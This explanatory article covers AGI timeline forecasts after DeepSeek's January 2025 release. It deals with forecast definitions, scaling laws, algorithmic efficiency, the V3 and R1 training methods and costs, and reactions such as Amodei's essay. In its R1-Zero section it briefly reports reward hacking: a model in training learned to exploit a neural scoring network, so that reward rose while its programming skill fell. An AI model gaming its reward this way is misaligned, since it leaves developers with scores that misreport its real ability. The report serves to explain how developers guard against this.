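# AGI timelines after DeepSeek: forecasts and the dispute over compute and efficiency, 2025 to 2026

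## What AGI forecasts predict and what drives AI progress

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, though forecasters disagree about exactly what counts. People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a "timeline".

A timeline usually rests on a view about what makes AI better. Developers can spend more computing power ("compute", in the field's jargon) on a model, or they can find methods that get more out of the compute they have. The balance between the two became a public argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones at a reported training cost of a few million dollars. It bears directly on dates. If methods improve very fast, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, companies could build AGI with far less compute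 than today's methods would need, and so perhaps much sooner. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development; many of the standard figures come from it.)

### What the date is a date for

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his annual State of AI Report with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), objects that nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong, because a year later one reader will say that AGI is here, another will say that it is far off, and neither will be able to refute the other. The 2025 report had predicted that shopping by AI agents would take off and gave figures, including 5% of a large retailer's online sales. Agents did some shopping but fell short of those figures, so Benaich could record the prediction as a miss.

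Forecasters who do define AGI define it very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in each mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

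The forecasting site Metaculus has collected predictions since August 2020 on a question with a different standard. Under its conditions, an AI must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to unmask it, and must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. A single demonstration of each is enough. The AI must also score at least 75% on every subject of a broad question-and-answer test and 90% on average, and 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems.

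A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Software that outdid professionals in every office job would meet the institute's definition even if it couldn't assemble a model car, which Metaculus requires. That robotics condition could also keep a system that was already transforming research from qualifying. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice with a focus on AI risk, argues that the Metaculus conditions leave out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could satisfy them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

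The resulting dates are about twenty years apart. The institute's experts gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026 (on a condition explained below), while the Metaculus median in the second half of the year was November 2030. Some of that gap must come from who was forecasting, since Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI, and nobody can say how much comes from the definitions. But wording alone can change forecasts a lot. In a 2023 survey, published AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the phrasing that AI Impacts records. They gave only a 20% chance, as 80,000 Hours reports, that machines would be able to do the same for all occupations by 2079. The two answers should have been close, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

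### Reading a median and a spread

A proper AGI forecast is a probability distribution over many dates, and the year quoted in headlines is normally its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives a median of 8 November 2030, with a lower quartile ("lower 25%") of 26 March 2028 and an upper quartile ("upper 75%") of October 2036. The forecasters therefore see a 25% chance that AGI arrives before the end of March 2028, a 50% chance that it arrives between then and October 2036, and a 25% chance that it arrives later or never.

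The bracket extends less than three years below the median and almost six above it, because a technology can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today. If 2031 begins without AGI, that would not refute the forecast. A one-year shift in the median is also small compared with the width of the bracket.

Conditions attached to a forecast matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute first obtained a probability that AGI would come before 2100 at all (the median expert put it at 80%), and then dates on the assumption that it does: a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Taking the assumption away means multiplying by 0.8, which leaves roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional median then falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline year. (This is rough arithmetic, since it combines medians from two separate answers.)

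### Training compute and scaling laws

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes the parameters. In its first stage, pretraining, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and learns to predict the next one. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, the count of elementary arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

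training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives 3 × 10²³. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, such as DeepSeek's, the rule counts only the parameters used.

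The same Epoch analysis found that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch checked this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. At fourfold growth, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 10²⁵ FLOP, and at fivefold growth, 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that the largest known training run by 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

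Companies pay for this because the return has been unusually predictable. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text, and loss falls along a smooth curve as training grows. Such a curve is a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, nicknamed Chinchilla after the model they trained with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Cutting the removable part of the loss by a given fraction always takes the same multiple of compute. If, for example, the removable part is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of it, and removing a fifth of what remains takes another tenfold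 increase.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cautions that a model's loss does not accurately capture its performance on practical tasks, so a scaling law predicts the loss of next year's model much better than it predicts which jobs that model can do.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Chinchilla also shows that a better training method can substitute for more hardware, since developers who switched to its recipe got a better model from the same chips. A 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to use most of a growing compute budget for larger models and relatively little for more text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the earlier work had misjudged this trade-off, partly because its models were small. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.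 By the rule above, a compute budget a hundred times larger should therefore go to a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text.

Algorithmic efficiency measures gains like this one. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models, estimated that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

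The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the compute needed, and the usual measurements include that reduction. The 2024 figure leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and that omission became more serious within months.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) counts as the first reasoning models. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, that December. Earlier chatbots began their answer with the first token they produced. 80,000 Hours (2026) writes that they more or less "had to blurt out the first thing that popped into their head". Users could get them to work step by step by asking, but developers had not trained them heavily to do it well.

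A reasoning model gets a further stage of training by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, typically in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. It learns to write out a long chain of intermediate working before it replies, in which it tries an approach, notices errors and starts again. Reasoning models therefore reason better than earlier models and also spend much longer doing it.

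Extra thinking time uses more inference compute, the computing that runs the finished model. A developer pays for this with every question, but pays to train the model only once. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the parameters no longer need adjusting. For a model of GPT-3's size, a 500-token answer takes roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 50,000 tokens of working takes a hundred times that. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as about 1.8 billion of the short answers or 18 million of the long ones. According to 80,000 Hours, going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but the world does not have enough chips to give ordinary questions ten or a hundred minutes.

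### Effective compute, with a worked example

To compare hardware and methods on one scale, researchers multiply them:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Efficiency is measured relative to a base year, so the product is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with that year's methods. The measure works less well for models trained on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation, because the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the larger one.

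Take the middle of Epoch's range for training compute, growth of 4.5-fold a year, and the 2024 estimate of 3-fold for efficiency. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. To divide the credit between two factors that multiply, one uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log 3 / log 13.5 ≈ 0.42

Efficiency supplies about 42% of the growth and physical compute about 58%. Epoch's November 2026 figure for compute growth, 5-fold a year since 2020, would lower the efficiency share only to 41%. The efficiency estimate is less certain. In 2026, one Epoch researcher's best guess for efficiency growth, including later stages of training, was closer to 10-fold a year, which would raise the share to about 60%.

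Growth in compute is likely to slow. 80,000 Hours argues that, at current rates, by about 2032 AI will use so much of the world's chips and electricity that little will be left to add, and a single training run could cost a trillion dollars or more. In the extreme case where compute stops growing but efficiency still triples every year, effective compute would also triple every year, and an advance that used to take one year would take about 2.4. Over five years the gain would be 243-fold, compared with roughly 450,000-fold if both kept growing. Progress would be well under half as fast as before, but still fast compared with most technologies. These estimates assume that efficiency can keep improving at that rate without growth in compute.

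### More compute, better methods, or both together

Many people in the field regard compute as the main driver of AI progress. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, stated this view clearly in May 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. Karpathy recalls that around 2011 researchers lacked ideas, and a computer ten times bigger would not have helped much. With GPT-3, he says, a model improved at a wide variety of tasks just by being larger, and better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", though he adds that this may not last forever. The regularity of scaling laws supports this view, and so does a projection from GPT-3 that came close to the size of GPT-4. On this view, access to chips determines how fast AI advances, and a country or company without them falls behind.

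The opposing view gives methods at least as much weight as compute. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that efficiency has contributed about as much to effective compute as growth in resources has. Some people go further and conclude that scarce compute matters less than it seems. At a threefold improvement a year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a ninth in two years, so a company with a ninth of its rival's chips could then match today's best model. The post does not draw this conclusion. Its author expects compute to remain crucial for the most advanced models and accepts that researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods.

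The 42% figure does not show how fast methods would improve, or how much they would help, if compute were scarce, which is what forecasters want to know. It divides up growth from a period when compute and methods were both rising, and Epoch AI concedes that this makes their contributions hard to separate.

New methods might help much less at small scale, because some improve performance only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single efficiency factor with a function, f(C), defined so that a new method using compute C/f(C) matches the old one using C. If f is constant, the gain is the same for everyone. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The models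 were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, but the Transformer's advantage clearly grew with scale over that range.

This dependence would slow progress in the frozen-compute example. Suppose half of the yearly tripling, measured on a log scale, comes from existing methods working better as compute grows. With compute frozen, efficiency would then grow about 1.7-fold a year (the square root of three), and an advance that used to take one year would take nearly five. A company short of chips would also gain less from the same published method than a rival with plenty. The savings DeepSeek achieved may depend on scale too. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the most effective innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model work best at large scale.

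## January 2025: what DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model of the kind behind an ordinary chatbot, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). R1 is V3's network with further training, mostly by reinforcement learning. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters. The "$6 million" that became famous with R1 is the cost of V3's final training run, and most of the methods that kept it low belong to V3 too.

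### V3: a large network that runs in small parts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and normally contains most of the parameters. In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek divided the feed-forward part into 257 small networks, called "experts". One expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and runs only the eight with the highest scores. It then adds up the outputs, giving more weight to those from higher-scoring experts.

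Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so V3 needed about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a "dense" network of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token. The real saving is smaller, because a dense network that large would probably be a better model. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with eleven times V3's active parameters. The base version of V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, though better training data may explain part of that. The design doesn't save memory, since running V3 still requires storing all 671 billion parameters.

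If a few experts get most of the tokens, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead made a small adjustment after every training step, so that experts with too many tokens became less likely to be chosen and those with too few became more likely. The adjustment affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get. On a test model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with this method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

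Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections, made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Moving the data took about as long as computing on it. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that avoided most of the delay by having each chip compute on one batch of data while another was in transit. Without any overlap, training could have taken nearly twice as long.

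### Less memory for each token

When a model produces a new token, the attention part of each layer uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a "key", which determines how relevant that token is, and a "value", which carries its information. Recomputing these lists for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. With long texts the cache becomes very large, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

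Each V3 layer has 128 attention "heads" working in parallel, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each. A standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 are a compressed list from which it reconstructs the keys and values for all the heads, and the other 64 carry the token's position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, the cache would shrink from about 512 gigabytes to 9, assuming two bytes per number.

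This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many rival models already saved memory by sharing keys and values between attention heads. The compression makes the finished model cheaper to run, which matters most for reasoning models, but does little to reduce the cost of training.

### Coarser numbers, and two tokens at a time

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory those numbers take up. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software normally rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits. If most entries are near 0.001 and one is 1,000, the small ones all round to zero. DeepSeek instead rescaled the numbers in small groups, using groups of 128 for the data flowing through the network and 128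 × 128 blocks for the parameters, so that an extreme value affects the rounding only in its own group.

Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products together. In one test on the H800, with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into 32-bit numbers after every 128 products, and kept the most sensitive parts of the network, including attention, at higher precision. To check the method, it trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* presents V3's training as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model.

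DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at each position, the next one and the one after it, which gives the model more to learn from the same text. On the 229-billion-parameter test model, this method raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, but most other gains were small and the MMLU score again fell slightly.

The second prediction is more clearly useful after training. V3 can predict an extra token and check it in the next pass, and between 85% and 90% of these predictions are correct. Each pass then yields almost 1.9 tokens instead of one, and V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast after accounting for the extra computation.

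### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero. Developers had usually taught models to reason by first showing them solutions written by people. DeepSeek suspected this might hold a model back, because people leave out much of the checking and backtracking they do to reach an answer. So it skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3.

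Software checked the model's answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known answer, and for a programming problem, it ran the code against a set of tests. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning between special markers, but neither reward depended on how it reasoned.

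DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score the model's answers, because models in training learn to exploit a scoring network's mistakes. This happened when DeepSeek later used one to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

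advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely, within limits on how much one update can change the model. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have received +0.58 and the failure −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards are identical and provide no training signal, so the most useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

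The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group average, which saves the memory and computing the second network would use. GRPO doesn't obviously produce a better model. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

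R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Longer answers and checking spread because attempts that included them succeeded more often, even though DeepSeek had rewarded neither.

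Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened reasoning abilities that the base model, V3, already had in a weak and unreliable form. V3's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it included many worked-out solutions. The text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose.

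### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and the model was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. To get a usable product, DeepSeek started again from the base version of V3. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's correct solutions. This initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. A round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, brought it back up to 74.0%.

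DeepSeek then used that model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3's base version on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with general requests, and neural networks scored the answers to the general requests for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to give the model less time to learn to exploit them.

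The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, it scored 87.6%, up from R1-Zero's 24.7%. Nearly all of R1's mathematical ability therefore came from the simple method, and the later stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

DeepSeek also improved six much smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, by fine-tuning them on the same 800,000 examples without any reinforcement learning. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Distillation can evidently pass on much of a strong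 reasoning model's skill for a small fraction of the original effort.

### R1 against o1

The full version of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the best reasoning model then generally available. The table gives the main results from *DeepSeek-R1*, with V3 for comparison. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
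| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
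| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was somewhat behind in science and code editing. It also answered far fewer factual questions correctly. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The two companies may have tested slightly differently, and leads of less than a percentage point mean very little.

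Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. DeepSeek removed close matches but concedes that it could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because it appeared after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, which suggests that R1 was close to o1 but slightly behind. R1 had caught up only with the best released model, since OpenAI had by then announced the stronger o3 but not released it.

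R1 needed a lot of inference compute to reason through problems. On competition problems from 2024, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. More tokens alone did little for GPT-4o. Sampling 64 answers to each AIME problem and taking the most common one raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so the extra tokens helped R1 because it had learned to use them.

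### Taking the $6 million apart

DeepSeek calculated its famous cost figure for V3 by multiplying the hours its chips worked on the model by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800. It gave a similar account for R1 only in September 2025, in the expanded version of the paper published in *Nature*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
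| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1's additional cost** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Together the two models cost about $5.9 million to train. The extra training for R1 used 5% as many chip hours as V3's training, yet it doubled the AIME score. This made reasoning look very cheap to add, at least for a company that already had a strong base model.

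The hours are believable. By the rule of thumb for training compute, pretraining V3 took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about ten times as much as GPT-3 and a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Spread over 2.664 million hours, it means that each chip did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The H800's rated maximum is roughly 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, and large training runs commonly achieve a third or so of the 16-bit maximum. Anyone can count V3's parameters, since they are public. The number of training tokens rests on DeepSeek's word.

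The $2 price is an assumption, and at $4 the bill for V3 would be $11 million, but the omissions matter more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. Any failed attempts before the final run would also be excluded, although the final run itself never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The R1 total also leaves out trials that DeepSeek ran on older chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

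Some of V3's later training used data from specialist models and an early version of R1, and 5,000 hours seems too few to include building those models as well. Neither total includes salaries.

Neither figure includes the purchase of the hardware. A rental price covers a share of that cost, but a company that wants to train such a model must own a cluster or find one to rent for two months. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, before buildings, networking and power. So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with a finished recipe and rented chips, but a poor guide to what DeepSeek had to spend to reach that point.

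Rivals' cost figures are scarce and less detailed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, without giving an exact figure. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it is roughly four to nine times DeepSeek's figure for V3. The two models were broadly comparable, though V3 was better at contest mathematics and Claude was better at fixing real software and at graduate-level science. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, but did not explain what that covered.

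Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the closest comparison because Meta published its chip hours. Training it took 30.8 million hours on H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H800s. That is eleven times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's assumed hourly price. On comparable terms, V3 was somewhere between four and twenty times cheaper than American models. The far larger gaps that circulated during the market panic of late January came from comparing the cost of one training run with companies' entire spending on AI.

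### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for more than a year. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, the first new architecture came with V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026. V4 is still a mixture of experts, but it activates an even smaller share of its parameters. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also compressed the attention memory further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the model merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and how each new token then draws on only a selection of the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 did. DeepSeek still uses GRPO as part of the training for more than ten specialist models, which it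 then distils into one.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model, released that September, that uses the same expert design in every layer and compresses the cache further. Franzen (2026), covering the launch for VentureBeat, gives the model's off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens.

DeepSeek used more compute as well as better methods. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule for estimating training compute, about three times as much as V3. A threefold increase over sixteen months is well below the industry's usual pace. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek itself put V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models.

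## Early 2025: what the release was taken to show about compute

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in Nvidia fell by 16.86%. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). If a Chinese company could match the best American models for a few million dollars, technology companies might be buying far more chips than they needed. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025), a post for people who work on AI safety, noted that OpenAI and its partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years, and that Microsoft intended to spend $80 billion on data centres that year.

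The timing suggests that publicity moved the market more than technical news did. DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost a month before the crash. Just before the crash, DeepSeek's chatbot app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Nvidia's shares regained most of the loss in February. A share price is a poor guide to AGI, since a chip maker's profits could fall either because AI had stalled or because it had become cheap and was spreading fast.

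People who looked more closely at the release also disagreed about what it meant for compute, and their conclusions implied different dates for AGI.

### Whether AGI still needed a huge budget

If DeepSeek's methods had made large compute budgets unnecessary, many more groups could try to build AGI, and one of them would probably succeed sooner. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the Washington think tank CSIS questioned whether American companies' massive compute budgets still secured their lead. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, saw an opportunity for European companies to build small models on top of existing large ones without risky investments in large models of their own. LintzA applied the idea to AGI, suggesting that China might already have enough compute to build it, in which case American export controls on chips would take effect too late.

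The release was weak evidence for this. DeepSeek had reached a level that OpenAI reached first, and did so after OpenAI's product had shown that the approach worked. Nobody has built AGI, so there is no such example to follow. Bruegel's plan also depends on somebody else continuing to pay for the large models.

DeepSeek also had substantial computing resources. Unconfirmed reports credited it with 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had two or three times as many. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's own chief executive called access to computing power the company's main obstacle. LintzA also mentions this and accepts that more compute still produces a better model.

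### Amodei's falling cost curve

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay within days of the crash. He argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what anyone following the field should have expected, and used three "dynamics" of AI development to explain why.

He first illustrates scaling laws with a made-up example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

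His second dynamic is "shifting the curve", in which better methods reduce the cost of reaching every point on that scale. A compute multiplier of two lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. Because these gains multiply, one improvement of 2 and four of 1.2 give a combined factor of about four.

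He guesses that a typical year also brings a fourfold gain. A paper his team published in 2020 put the yearly gain from better algorithms at only a factor of 1.68. His fourfold figure seems to also include better hardware, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's threefold estimate for algorithmic efficiency.

Developers usually put these savings into more capable models, because such models are worth so much more to them. A company with $100 million could use the twofold improvement to get the same 60% for half the money. Amodei expects it to spend the full $100 million instead and get what $200 million would have bought before, about 66% in his example.

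Occasionally developers also find something new to scale, which Amodei calls "shifting the paradigm". In 2024 this was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Every company was still spending very little on it, so raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", a short period in which any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. R1's extra training cost less than $300,000, which fits that description. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

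Amodei then estimated what V3 should have cost. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, and at his rate of improvement, the cost of the same performance would have fallen three- or fourfold since then. V3 was also weaker, by what he put at another factor of two, so it would normally have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. At $5.6 million, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, and behind the trend if Sonnet cost less. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

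Both factors are guesses by the head of a rival company, in an essay written to defend export controls. Assumptions more generous to DeepSeek would put V3 a little over a year ahead of the trend. If costs fall only threefold a year, nine months separated the two models, they were equally good and Sonnet cost $50 million, the trend predicts a cost of about $22 million for V3, four times DeepSeek's figure.

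A one-off fourfold gain in efficiency would not have changed AGI timelines much. By Epoch AI's figures, effective compute was growing about 13.5-fold a year, so the gain would be worth about six months of progress. A developer that had already found similar methods would benefit less.

The calculation does not cover R1, which Amodei considered much less interesting because it essentially replicated o1. He does not mention R1-Zero, which is a significant omission because the simplicity of R1-Zero's training made reasoning models easy for others to copy.

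DeepSeek's release did not change Amodei's forecast, because he had already allowed for falling costs and the model was in line with the decline he expected. He still thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, a more demanding standard than many definitions of AGI. He also still thought that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

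### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded to the news with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons had argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many more uses for cheap steam power. Nadella expected the use of AI to grow in the same way as it became more efficient.

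Whether he was right depends on how much usage grows when prices fall. Suppose a new method cuts the compute per answer to a tenth. If people ask for thirty times as many answers, total compute triples. If they ask for only three times as many, it falls by 70%, and Nvidia's investors would have been right to worry.

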